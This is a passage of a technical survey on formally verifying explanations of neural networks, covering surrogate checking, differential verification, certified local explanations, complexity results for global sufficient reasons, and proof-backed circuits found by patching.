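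The verifier's narrower task also makes verification feasible on networks too large to rewrite exactly. The verifier can discard millions of linear regions at once if they are irrelevant to the specification. An explanation cannot leave out a region without a bound on the resulting error, because a later question may depend on that region. A verifier can, however, check an explanation against its network if the comparison is written as a specification.

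## Can a verifier check an explanation against its network?

A verifier can check an explanation E against a network f over a domain D if the specification is the bounded-error standard from the first section:

|f(x) − E(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D

A program joins the network and the explanation into one system, which passes each input to both and returns the difference between their outputs. The verifier then tries to prove that this difference always stays between −ε and ε, or to find an input where it does not. If the explanation outputs a class instead of a number, the verifier tries to prove that the network and the explanation always give the same class.

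In the worst case, this check is as hard as ordinary verification. For example, "always negative" is a decision tree with a single leaf, and checking it against the small network from the first section means proving that y never exceeds 0.5. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete. Earlier work had shown the same for deciding whether two networks' outputs always stay within ε of each other.

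### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box of inputs and assigns one class to all of them, so the check becomes one ordinary verification problem per leaf. The rule "positive when exactly one input is above 0.5" has four leaves:

1. In the leaf where neither input is above 0.5, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval bounds put each hidden unit between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1, which is too loose.
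2. The verifier splits this leaf on the sign of x₁ − x₂. One hidden unit is then zero, so y is at most 0.5 in both cases. This proves that the network always gives a negative here, as the tree does.
3. The leaf where both inputs are above 0.5 has the same range of differences, so the same split proves it too.
4. In the leaf where only x₁ is above 0.5, the tree gives a positive. But at (0.51, 0.49) the network outputs 0.02, which is negative, so the leaf fails. The input (0.49, 0.51) refutes the fourth leaf.

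The result is more useful than the tree's fidelity of 75% because it shows that the tree is wrong only when it gives a positive.

The tree can become faithful if it can also output "not settled". Suppose a program divides the square into n by n equal cells, with n even, and a verifier checks each one. The network gives a single class within each cell except the n cells that its two decision boundaries cross. Those cells cover 1/n of the square, so a 10 by 10 grid leaves 10% unsettled and a 100 by 100 grid leaves 1%. Merging neighbouring cells reduces their number, but the tree still has to grow as the unsettled area shrinks.

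Trees for larger networks are harder to check, because a readable tree has few leaves and each one covers a large box. A tree with 15 single-feature splits restricts at most 15 features, so if the input is an image with 784 pixels, at least 769 of them can take any value in each leaf. The proofs for large image networks in the previous section were feasible because each covered only small changes to one photograph.

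Most extracted trees can be refuted without a verifier. Craven and Shavlik's trees disagreed with their networks on about 4% to 14% of test inputs, so a hundred random inputs would very probably reveal a disagreement. A verifier is more useful when sampling finds no disagreements, or when the claim is only that the surrogate is close to the network.

### Proving an error margin

A surrogate that claims only to be close can state a different margin in each part of the domain. For the small network, the same four leaves could hold these formulas:

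| Leaf | Surrogate's output | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Only x₁ above 0.5 | x₁ − x₂ | 0 |
| Only x₂ above 0.5 | x₂ − x₁ | 0 |
| Both above 0.5, or neither | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A verifier can prove all of them. In the first leaf, x₁ is larger than x₂, so h₁ is on, h₂ is off, and the network computes exactly x₁ − x₂. In the last row, y lies between 0 and 0.5, as the split above showed. This surrogate also determines the class of every input in the square, because 0.25 plus the margin of 0.25 is 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold.

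The verifier has to bound the difference between the network and the surrogate directly. In the first leaf, separate bounds would show that both outputs lie between 0 and 1, which proves only that they differ by at most 1.

A verifier can also compute the largest error instead of checking a guessed margin. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) compares a ReLU network with the controller it imitates, whose output is also linear in each of a finite number of regions. The difference between the two is linear in regions as well, so a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, can find its maximum. Here those variables record which units are on. The small network's best linear approximation is the constant 1/3, and its largest error is 2/3, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Solving these programs can take exponential time.

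A third approach sets the error margin before building the surrogate. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) replaces each unit's curve with straight pieces and proves that the output error is at most a weighted sum of the errors at the units. A program can therefore choose pieces that keep this sum within the margin. The resulting surrogate has a proven error bound, but it may still be too long to read.

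### A surrogate for an aircraft controller

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, tried to check a surrogate for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The real controller receives images from a camera on the wing, and nobody can define the set of all images it might see, so a second network generates an 8-by-16-pixel image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Together, the generator and the controller form a seven-layer ReLU network with four inputs and about 203,000 parameters.

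ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. They fitted a linear formula to the network's output around each cell and set the margins from the largest differences they observed. The specification for a cell is

Ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + U

where Ax + b is the linear formula and L and U are the lower and upper margins. The formulas were meant for a program that analyses the aircraft's motion, not for a human reader. But the check is the same one that a global surrogate needs.

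The verifiers α,β-CROWN and nnenum failed to settle about 80% of the cells. Most still timed out when α,β-CROWN had 12 hours per cell. In the cells they settled, most of the margins estimated from samples were correct, but in a few the network's output exceeded the claimed limit by about 5%.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues suspected that the form of the question was part of the difficulty. The verifiers accepted conditions on the inputs and on the outputs, but not conditions relating the two, so the team added connections that copied the inputs to the output layer.

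The results were much better in the 2026 competition, which included 60 queries based on this work. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine verifiers settled all 60, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. One of the nine was SobolBox, whose proofs are unsound. Time limits averaged 15 minutes per query. A new version of the competition's specification language allows several networks in one query, which makes comparisons easier to write.

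Checking all 16,384 cells at 15 minutes each would take about 170 days on one machine, or less than two days on a hundred. But the remaining cells may be harder to check than the 60 in the competition. Even a complete set of proofs would cover only images the generator can produce, which may differ from the images the camera captures.

### Comparing two networks

Researchers have developed faster methods for comparing a network with an altered copy of itself. Engineers often remove some of a network's weights to make it run faster, then want to know whether its behaviour has changed. A general verifier can compare the two versions by joining them, but if it bounds each one separately, the errors in the bounds add up.

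ReluDiff, which Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced in 2020, instead bounds the difference between the networks layer by layer. Suppose corresponding layers have weights w and w′ and receive values z and z′. Then

wz − w′z′ = w(z − z′) + (w − w′)z′

The first term carries forward the difference accumulated in earlier layers, and the second adds the difference between the weights. If the two networks are identical, both terms are zero in every layer, so the bound on the difference stays zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example of this.

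Suppose a copy of the small network computes 0.9h₁ + h₂. Bounding each network separately gives 0 to 2 for the original and 0 to 1.9 for the copy, which shows only that the difference lies between −1.9 and 2. With the layer-by-layer method, the hidden units have no difference and the outputs differ only by 0.1h₁, so the difference lies between 0 and 0.1.

Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, combines this idea with bounds that track how values depend on shared inputs. They compared it with α,β-CROWN on pairs of original and pruned networks. The speed-up is the median over problems both tools solved.

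| Networks | Proofs by VeryDiff | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 150 | 121 | 15 times |
| Handwritten digits | 352 | 175 | 517 times |
| Particle collisions | 77 | 18 | 325 times |

Teuber and colleagues caution that VeryDiff's speed-up on the digits may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent most of its time refining its bounds. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples on the digits, 110 against VeryDiff's 62. The digit proofs cover only small changes to particular images.

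The particle networks had to choose the same class only where the original network's confidence was above a threshold. If the original is at least 90% confident, its top score leads every other score by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The pruned network will then choose the same class if its leads differ from the original's by less than 2.2. Without a threshold, the original's lead may be close to zero, so a tiny difference could change the class. For three of the networks, though, both tools could prove agreement only above a confidence of 99.99999%.

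The same reasoning applies to explanations. The first section described a surrogate that rounds both inputs to one decimal place and is never more than 0.1 away from y. The surrogate must therefore give the right class wherever y is more than 0.1 from the threshold of 0.5, which is 80% of the square.

However, the speed-up from layer-by-layer comparison depends on the two networks having similar weights. The two-unit and three-unit networks from the first section give identical outputs on the unit square, but their weights differ. Pairing their units in order and applying the formula above with interval bounds gives bounds of −3 and 3 on the difference in outputs, which is no better than bounding the networks separately. A decision tree has no corresponding layers to compare. These methods are therefore good at checking a slightly altered network, but such a network is usually as hard to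 read as the original.

### Verifying a surrogate and using it instead

A proof about a surrogate applies to its network only if someone has also proved how closely the two match. VIPER (Bastani et al., 2018) avoids this comparison by extracting a decision tree from a neural network controller, verifying the tree, and then using it to control the system in place of the network.

This can make the system safer, because the verified tree makes the decisions. But verifying the tree does not explain the network or show that the network is safe. In the pole-balancing example from the section on surrogates, the tree chose a different action from the network in about 13% of test states. A proof that such a tree always keeps the pole upright would not show what the network does in those states.

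The aircraft study keeps the network, so its conclusions depend on the margins. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found that the aircraft stays on the runway from 84% of the cells, or 83% after they widened the margins by 10%. This result applies to the network only if the margins are correct wherever the analysis uses them, and the verifiers had not established that for most cells.

### Certified explanations of single inputs

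Verifiers can check explanations of much larger networks if each explanation concerns only one input. VeriX+ and the newer FaVeX both search for a set of features that, when held fixed, keeps the network's predicted class the same as long as the other features change by no more than ε. This guarantee is weaker than that of the local sufficient reason from the first section, which lets the other features take any value.

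De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe the basic procedure. The program goes through the features one by one, using a verifier to check whether the class can change when the current feature varies together with all those already found harmless. If the verifier proves that the class can't change, the feature joins the harmless set. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the feature becomes part of the explanation.

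In the small network, the input (0.9, 0.1) gives y = 0.8. With ε = 0.25, y stays at 0.55 or above if only x₁ varies, so x₁ can be left out of the explanation. If x₂ varies as well, y can fall to 0.3, so the explanation is {x₂}. A program that tested x₂ first would return {x₁}. Both certificates are correct, but they give different features as the reason for the same decision.

On large networks, many of the verifier's calls time out. The usual procedure adds the features being tested in those calls to the explanation, which can then cover much of an image. FaVeX puts them in a separate "unknown" group and lets them vary in later checks. It also saves time by testing features in batches and reusing parts of earlier proofs. De Palma and colleagues demonstrate it on a digit image and a network with about 230,000 ReLU units. The pixels with a confirmed counterexample cover only a small part of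 the image, which makes the result easier to read, but the unknown pixels remain unresolved.

### Why local certificates do not add up to a global explanation

Certifying many inputs does not produce a global explanation, because each certificate covers so little of the domain. In the example above, the certificate {x₂} holds only when x₂ is exactly 0.1 and x₁ is between 0.65 and 1. These inputs form a line segment, which has no area, so even a million such certificates would cover 0% of the square.

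A certificate covers a box with some volume only if every feature is harmless. Even then, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.25, each box is at most 0.5 wide in every direction, so covering all 784-pixel images would take at least 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. Inputs close to a decision boundary cannot have such a box, because the class changes inside it.

Certificates for a random sample of inputs can support a probabilistic claim about the network. If the network passes a robustness check at 300 random inputs, then with 95% confidence it would pass at at least about 99% of inputs from the same distribution. This shows that small changes to an input rarely affect the network's decision, but it does not describe which decisions the network makes. Even after reading a thousand local explanations, an inspector would still have no rule for predicting the decision on the next applicant.

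Local certificates combine into a global one when their regions cover the whole domain and each certificate describes the network's output in its region. The aircraft surrogate has this form, with one formula and one pair of margins for each cell. It needs only 16,384 cells because it divides two of the four inputs, and each formula must hold for all permitted values of the other two. Dividing each of the 20 fields on a loan form into 128 intervals would produce about 10⁴² cells.

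## What does complexity theory say about computing global explanations?

The programs described so far take much longer as networks gain inputs and units. Better programs might fix this, or the slowdown might be unavoidable. Complexity theory can sometimes show that no program could be fast on every network unless P equals NP.

### Ranking models by how hard they are to question

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, rank types of model by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about them. Their models take yes-or-no features and return a yes or a no. If a bank's model refuses an applicant, the questions are:

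1. How few fields would have to change for the model to approve her?
2. Do these particular fields guarantee the refusal, whatever the other fields contain?
3. What is the smallest set of fields that guarantees it?
4. If these fields stay as they are, how many ways of filling in the others lead to approval?

One type of model counts as more interpretable than another on a given question if the question falls into an easier complexity class for that model. By this definition, decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks on all four questions. To answer the last question for a tree, a program only has to add up the inputs covered by the tree's approving leaves. For a neural network, the same question is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. Most researchers believe this is harder than anything in NP or Σ₂ᵖ.

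Linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, are easier to explain than networks on the first three questions and equally hard on the fourth. Neither linear models nor trees are easier to explain overall. Finding the smallest guaranteeing set is easy for a linear model and NP-complete for a tree, while counting is easy for a tree and #P-complete for a linear model.

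This mostly agrees with common opinion about which models are readable, but Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one. Their definition measures how computing time grows, so it does not distinguish a tree with ten leaves from one with a million.

### From one applicant to all of them

All four questions concern a single input. In 2024, Bassan and colleagues compared the last three with their global versions, again for yes-or-no features. A local sufficient reason, as in the first section, is a set of features that fixes the output for one input. A set S is a global sufficient reason if it does this for every input, which means that any two inputs that agree on S get the same output.

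| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a local reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Check a global reason | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest local reason | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the smallest global reason | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |

(For the last two rows, the exact problem is whether a reason with at most k features exists.)

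The results for linear models look odd, because people often choose these models for their simplicity. Take five features that are each 0 or 1, and a model that answers yes when

3a + 5b + 8c + 14d + e ≥ 20

If all five features are 1, the smallest local reason is {c, d}, since these two already contribute 22. A program finds it by adding contributions, largest first, until the total passes the threshold.

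A global reason has to include e. This feature adds only 1, so it changes the answer only when the other four contribute exactly 19, which is possible because 5 + 14 = 19. If the threshold were 21, the other four would have to contribute exactly 20. No combination of them does, so the reason could leave out e. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Four numbers have 16 combinations, but 60 have about 10¹⁸. Bassan and colleagues use this problem to prove the two hardness results for linear models in the table.

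Global explanations are easier to check for trees because a program can compare the leaves in pairs. A set S fails if two leaves with different classes can contain inputs that agree on S. A tree with 1,000 leaves has about 500,000 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. Simas used the same kind of comparison to check the digit classifier from the first section without testing every possible input.

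### Why the minimal global reason is unique

A sufficient reason is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any feature is removed. A single output can have a huge number of minimal local reasons. For example, if a network answers yes when at least 51 of its 101 input features are on, then for the input with all features on, any 51 features form a minimal local reason, which gives about 2 × 10²⁹ of them. The same network has only one minimal global reason, which contains all 101 features.

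Bassan and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. Simas gives a short version of the argument. Suppose S₁ and S₂ are both global sufficient reasons, and inputs x and z agree on the features the two sets share. Let t be a third input that copies x on S₁ and z everywhere else.

1. On S₁, t agrees with x, so f(t) = f(x).
2. On S₂, t agrees with z. The features of S₂ outside S₁ come from z, and on the shared features x and z are the same. So f(t) = f(z).
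3. Therefore f(x) = f(z), which means that the shared features are sufficient on their own.

If there were two different minimal reasons, their shared features would form a smaller one, which is a contradiction.

A program can therefore find the smallest global reason by testing features one at a time, in any order. It has to keep a feature if and only if changing that feature alone changes the output for some input. For a form with 20 fields, this takes 20 calls to a verifier, each comparing two copies of the network as in the monotonicity example. To find the smallest local reason, a program may have to call the verifier on up to 2²⁰ sets of fields, or about a million.

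The complexity classes differ for the same reason. To prove that no global reason has ten features or fewer, one can name eleven features and give, for each, a pair of inputs showing that every global reason must include it. Those eleven pairs can be checked by running the network, so the problem is in coNP. There seems to be no comparably short proof that a local reason with ten features does not exist.

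The global task is easier than the local one only if the user wants the smallest local reason. The one-at-a-time procedure also finds a minimal local reason in 20 calls, although a different order may give a different and larger set. Even when the global task is easier, it can still be slow, because each call solves a coNP-complete problem.

Uniqueness also depends on the domain, which must contain the mixed input t. If all applicants opened their first account at 18, as in the earlier example, age and credit history determine each other. If the network's decision depends only on age, then {age} and {credit history} are both minimal global reasons on this domain. Simas proves that excluding some combinations can make choosing a sufficient set within a size limit Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as hard as the local task. A regulator who restricts the domain to realistic applicants may therefore get a smaller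 reason, but can lose the uniqueness that made a minimal reason easier to find.

### How little the minimal reason describes

A global sufficient reason is a true statement about every input, but it says only which features matter. Three simple functions of two yes-or-no features show how much this leaves out:

| x₁ | x₂ | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
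| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Changing x₁ alone changes the output of AND when x₂ is 1, of OR when x₂ is 0, and of XOR in both cases. The same holds with x₁ and x₂ swapped, so all three functions have the minimal global reason {x₁, x₂}. Of the 16 possible functions of two binary features, ten have this reason. A reader who knows only the reason cannot predict the output for any input.

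The features left out of a reason can be more informative than those in it. If age is not in the minimal reason, and the domain allows every combination of fields, then changing an applicant's age alone never changes the decision. This is the fairness rule that Boetius and Leue formalise, and it has the same weakness, because credit history can act as a proxy for age.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, remark that strict global reasons often include nearly all features. A feature must be included if it changes the outcome of even one borderline case. Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding their income in thousands to 0.001 for every letter in their surname. Near the threshold, one letter can decide the outcome, so the reason lists the surname alongside income, without showing that the surname hardly ever matters.

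### Allowing some exceptions

The 2026 paper therefore relaxes the requirement. Draw an input x at random, then draw a second input z from those that agree with x on the features in S. Let v(S) be the probability that the network gives both the same output. The set S is a global δ-sufficient reason if v(S) ≥ δ. With δ = 0.95, for example, knowing the features in S leaves a 5% chance at most that the two outputs differ. For two features that are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the values are:

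| Known features | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Bassan and colleagues prove that v is monotone, meaning that adding a feature to S never lowers it. Take a group of inputs that agree on S, and let a new yes-or-no feature split it into parts containing shares P₁ and P₀ of the group. If g₁ and g₀ are the proportions of positive outputs in the two parts, the split raises v within the group by

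2 · P₁ · P₀ · (g₁ − g₀)²

which can't be negative. For AND, learning x₁ splits the four inputs in half, with proportions 1/2 and 0, and the formula gives the increase of 0.125 in the table.

The local version is not monotone. Suppose each of two fields is red, green or blue, and a network answers yes unless exactly one field is red. It answers yes to (red, red). Five of the nine possible inputs get a yes (56%), but only one of the three whose first field is red does (33%). So fixing the first field as red lowers the probability of a yes from 56% to 33%. If δ is 50%, a program that starts with both fields and removes one at a time will stop immediately, because either field alone gives 33%, even though the empty set would be enough.

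If v is monotone, the one-at-a-time procedure always ends with a minimal set, because if removing any one feature takes v below δ, removing several does too. The remaining difficulty is computing v, which involves counting over all inputs. For decision trees with independent features, exact computation takes polynomial time. For neural networks, Bassan and colleagues replace the set of all inputs with a fixed dataset. They show that finding a minimal global reason then takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, while the local version is still NP-hard for neural networks.

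The global calculation takes little compute. With 10,000 applicants and 20 fields, the program runs the network 10,000 times and stores the outputs in a table. It then evaluates v at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 times, each time only grouping and counting rows.

The result is minimal but might not be the smallest. Bassan and colleagues offer approximations to the smallest that rely on a further property. When features are independent, v is supermodular, which means a feature adds at least as much to a set as to any smaller set within it. For XOR, the first feature adds nothing and the second adds 0.5. The opposite property, submodularity, holds for contrastive reasons, which are sets of features that alter the output when changed. For these, a greedy algorithm finds a set whose size is within a factor of order ln m of the smallest, where m is the number of rows in the dataset. For 10,000 rows,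 ln m is about 9, which is a weak guarantee for a form with 20 fields. For sufficient reasons, the bound has an additional term.

Real datasets also rarely have independent features. The paper gives an example in which the output equals x₁, and x₂ is correlated with x₁. Learning x₂ first raises v by 0.08, but learning it after x₁ adds nothing, so v is no longer supermodular. Monotonicity doesn't require independence, so the polynomial-time result for minimal sets still holds.

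### What a guarantee on a dataset covers

Once the program has stored the outputs, it never uses the network again, so two networks that agree on the 10,000 applicants get the same explanation even if they differ on everyone else. Using a fixed dataset avoids the hard part of the problem, which is ruling out exceptions among inputs that nobody has tried.

The guarantee can even be empty. Suppose the dataset records each applicant's income to the nearest cent, and no two incomes are the same. Then no other row matches an applicant's income, so v({income}) = 1 and income alone is by definition a global sufficient reason with no exceptions. So is a unique application number, even if it has no effect on the network. Sorting incomes into a few broad bands would avoid this extreme case, but with enough fields most rows will still be unique. The digit classifier shows a milder form of the problem,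 since it needs more blocks over all inputs than on the held-out images.

With a few yes-or-no fields and a large random sample, v on the dataset should be close to v for new applicants from the same population. But v is an average, like fidelity, so a set with v = 0.999 may still fail to determine the decision for a small group, and the explanation doesn't identify that group.

The minimal global reason is also no longer unique. For some functions and some δ below 1, the number of minimal global reasons grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ for n features, so two inspectors who use the same network and dataset could get different correct answers. An inspector could instead estimate v from random samples of the full domain, but Bassan and colleagues leave open how a program could still guarantee minimality when v contains sampling errors.

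### Circuits are hard to find too

Circuits can describe more than feature sets can, because they include how the network combines its inputs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a ReLU network's output is NP-hard, even if the circuit only has to work for one known input. Testing a candidate circuit on one input only requires running it, but a network with 300 units has about 10⁹⁰ candidates.

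Finding a global circuit adds a second difficulty, because each candidate must be tested on every input. Like finding the smallest local reason, deciding whether some circuit with at most 50 units matches the network everywhere combines a search over candidates with a hard check of each one. Adolfi and colleagues also find that many of the problems they study remain hard when the size of the network or circuit is restricted, or when an approximate answer is enough.

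Circuits lack the uniqueness that helps with global feature sets. Suppose two hidden units always compute the same value, and the network outputs yes when their sum is above zero. Deleting either unit changes no output, but deleting both turns every yes into a no. There are then two smallest circuits, and a program that removes units one at a time will return one or the other depending on which unit it removes first. In larger networks, the order of removal can also affect the size of the final circuit.

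Adolfi and colleagues find some easier problems. A program can quickly find a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one unit it needs to do so. However, the circuit's other units may be unnecessary, so the circuit could be nearly as large as the network.

### What worst-case results imply for trained networks

A hardness proof shows that some networks in a class are hard to explain, usually by constructing networks that encode another hard problem, but it does not show that training produces such networks. The subset-sum proof for linear models, for instance, needs weights that gain digits as the number of features grows. If a model has 60 features and its weights are positive whole numbers below 1,000, no combination of weights totals more than 59,940, so a program can list the possible totals instead of searching about 10¹⁸ combinations.

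Neural networks with few inputs are another exception. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of linear regions grows only polynomially with the number of units. A program can then check a global reason by comparing regions in pairs, as it compares the leaves of a tree. Consistent with this, verifiers did well on the five-input aircraft networks. Some even settled every problem that encoded 3-SAT.

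These successes don't show that trained networks are easy in general. In the taxiway study, verifiers failed on most of the cells, even though the network had only four inputs and nobody had designed it to be difficult. Without a proof that covers trained networks, we have to test each one to find out whether it is manageable.

Complexity classes also describe how computation grows with input size, whereas an inspector has one network of a fixed size. When n is 1,000, an exponential method that takes 2^(n/100) steps needs only 1,024, while a polynomial method that takes n¹⁰ steps needs 10³⁰. Problems in the same class can also differ greatly in difficulty. Finding the smallest global reason is coNP-complete for both a linear model and a deep network, but nobody would expect the two to take the same time in practice. Barceló and colleagues use a finer theory that also tracks quantities such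 as the number of layers, and show that some questions are harder for deeper networks.

The results imply that, if P and NP differ, no program can find the smallest global reason for every ReLU network, always correctly and in polynomial time. Faster hardware doesn't change this. Every practical method must therefore run for a very long time on some networks, return "unknown", accept a reason that is larger than necessary, cover only a dataset, or handle only an easier class of models, such as additive ones.

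How much the worst case matters also depends on who built the network. A developer who wants to hide a defect could deliberately make the network hard to analyse, while one with nothing to hide has no reason to do so and may train it to be easy to analyse. The rewritten networks in the 2025 verification competition show that a program can make a network harder to verify without changing what it computes.

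## Can explanations drawn from a network's internals be guaranteed?

A circuit might show how a network computes its answers, because it consists of the network's own units and connections, whereas a surrogate built only from the network's inputs and outputs can't. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output is NP-hard, but researchers can look for a fairly small circuit instead and test whether it works.

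### Testing a circuit by patching

The usual test is called patching:

1. Choose the units that are supposed to produce the behaviour.
2. Run the network on a test input, but replace the output of every other unit with a value that doesn't come from this input.
3. Compare the result with the original network's output.

To find a circuit, a program can start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time. It leaves the component out if the network's output on the test inputs stays within a chosen tolerance.

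The result depends on the replacement values. For example, someone might propose h₁ alone as the circuit for the small network from the first section, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂. At (0.9, 0.1), the network returns 0.8.

| Value put in place of h₂ | Circuit's output |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.8 |
| The average of h₂ over the unit square, 1/6 | 0.97 |
| The value of h₂ at another input, (0.2, 0.7) | 1.3 |

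The circuit looks perfect with zero as the replacement value, but it is wrong by 0.5 with a value from another input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) note in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that critics consider zero arbitrary, because a unit may never have output zero during training.

The test inputs matter just as much. With zero in place of h₂, the circuit is right only on the half of the square where x₁ ≥ x₂, so it would pass on any sample from that half. A circuit that passes on a sample can therefore still be wrong elsewhere, as can a surrogate with high fidelity. For a circuit, the sample also has to cover the replacement values as well as the inputs.

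### Replacement models

Another approach replaces part of a network with something easier to read. In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, diagrams of how features inside a language model influence one another as it produces an answer. The graphs describe a replacement model, in which learned features replace some of the original model's calculations. Anthropic reported that its replacement model gave the same output as the original in about half of cases. At that rate, five random prompts would have about a 97% chance of revealing at least one disagreement.

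To draw an attribution graph for a prompt, Anthropic adds correction terms so that the result matches the original model exactly on that prompt. But the corrections are unexplained and fit only that prompt, so the graph is a local explanation.

### Circuits that come with a proof

Hadad and colleagues replace the sample with a verifier. Let f be the network and f_C the circuit, with the remaining units patched. They define two guarantees, each with a tolerance δ:

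- **Input robustness:** |f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within ε of a chosen input, with fixed replacement values.
- **Patching robustness:** |f_C(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ at the chosen input x, with replacement values taken from any input within ε of it.

Testing a sample of inputs can miss a failure very close to one of them. With h₂ set to zero, the circuit h₁ matches the small network exactly at (0.52, 0.50). If both inputs can change by up to 0.05, they can reach (0.47, 0.55), where the network returns 0.08 and the circuit returns zero. That difference exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, so the circuit isn't input-robust.

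To check input robustness, Hadad and colleagues use the verifier α,β-CROWN to compare the circuit with the network, as it would compare a surrogate with the network. To check patching robustness, they give the network and the circuit different inputs and copy the replacement values from the network into the circuit. Their program removes components one at a time, starting from the last layers, and makes a removal permanent only if the verifier proves that the circuit still meets the guarantee.

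They tested this on four image networks. Judging by its layer sizes, the largest has about 270,000 parameters. The components were single neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. Each circuit had to work for three test images, all from one class in the classification tasks. The table shows averages for input robustness.

| Task | Components | Change allowed per pixel (ε) | Size, found from samples | Share that passed the proof | Size, found with proofs | Time with proofs |
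|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The search based on samples took less than half a second, but most of its circuits failed on some image that differed only slightly from the ones used to find them. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, by between one and three components on average. (The pass rates leave out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.)

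The usual circuits passed the test for patching robustness 33% to 63% of the time, depending on the task and on whether the replacement values were zeros or averages. Finding a proven circuit took up to 90 minutes. On the photographs, where the tolerance was strict, the proven circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they simplified the network very little. The verifier also timed out on 31% of the checks there.

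In the classification tasks, the guarantee covers only the score of the correct class. If the network gives the correct digit 5.0 and the runner-up 3.5, a circuit that gives them 3.2 and 3.5 is within the tolerance of 2.0 but chooses the wrong digit. Hadad and colleagues also tried a stricter rule on the digits, which required the circuit to preserve half of the correct class's original lead over the runner-up. Of the circuits found from samples, 73% passed. As before, all the circuits found by the search with proofs passed.

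### Wider guarantees need larger circuits

A global explanation would have to cover far more than three images and their closest neighbours. Hadad and colleagues report what happened on the digits as they widened the range of inputs:

| Change allowed per pixel | Neurons in the proven circuit, out of 34 | Circuits from samples that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 14.5 | 46% |
| 0.01 | 15.8 | 19% |
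| 0.05 | 28.8 | 0% |

In the taxiing network, a change of 0.01 already required 7.9 of the 8 filters on average. Some of this growth may come from the verifier timing out, because the program has to keep a component if it can't prove that removing it is safe. But some of it is probably unavoidable, since a unit that is irrelevant to one image may be essential to another. A circuit that had to work for every possible image might be the entire network.

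Even a proven circuit can contain unnecessary parts. For example, a network could compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1. A program that tries removing one term at a time would keep all three, because each removal changes the output, even though the first two terms cancel and could be removed together.

Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They obtain this property by requiring both kinds of robustness at once and drawing the replacement values from a range of inputs at least as wide as the one the circuit has to handle. The proof also assumes that the units' values can be combined freely, meaning that if one unit can return a value on one input and another unit can return a value on a different input, some input must produce both. The small network breaks this assumption on the unit square, where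 h₁ reaches 1 at (1, 0) and h₂ reaches 1 at (0, 1), but no input makes both 1.

When the property does hold, it also helps researchers judge how close a circuit is to the smallest possible one. If removing a group of components from the whole network makes it fail, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of that group. A program can collect such groups and calculate the smallest number of components needed to include at least one from each. No faithful circuit can have fewer components than that. On the digit network, Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three neurons, which can take 6,579 verifier calls per image. In some runs, the circuit found by removing one neuron at a time had the minimum size.

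### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

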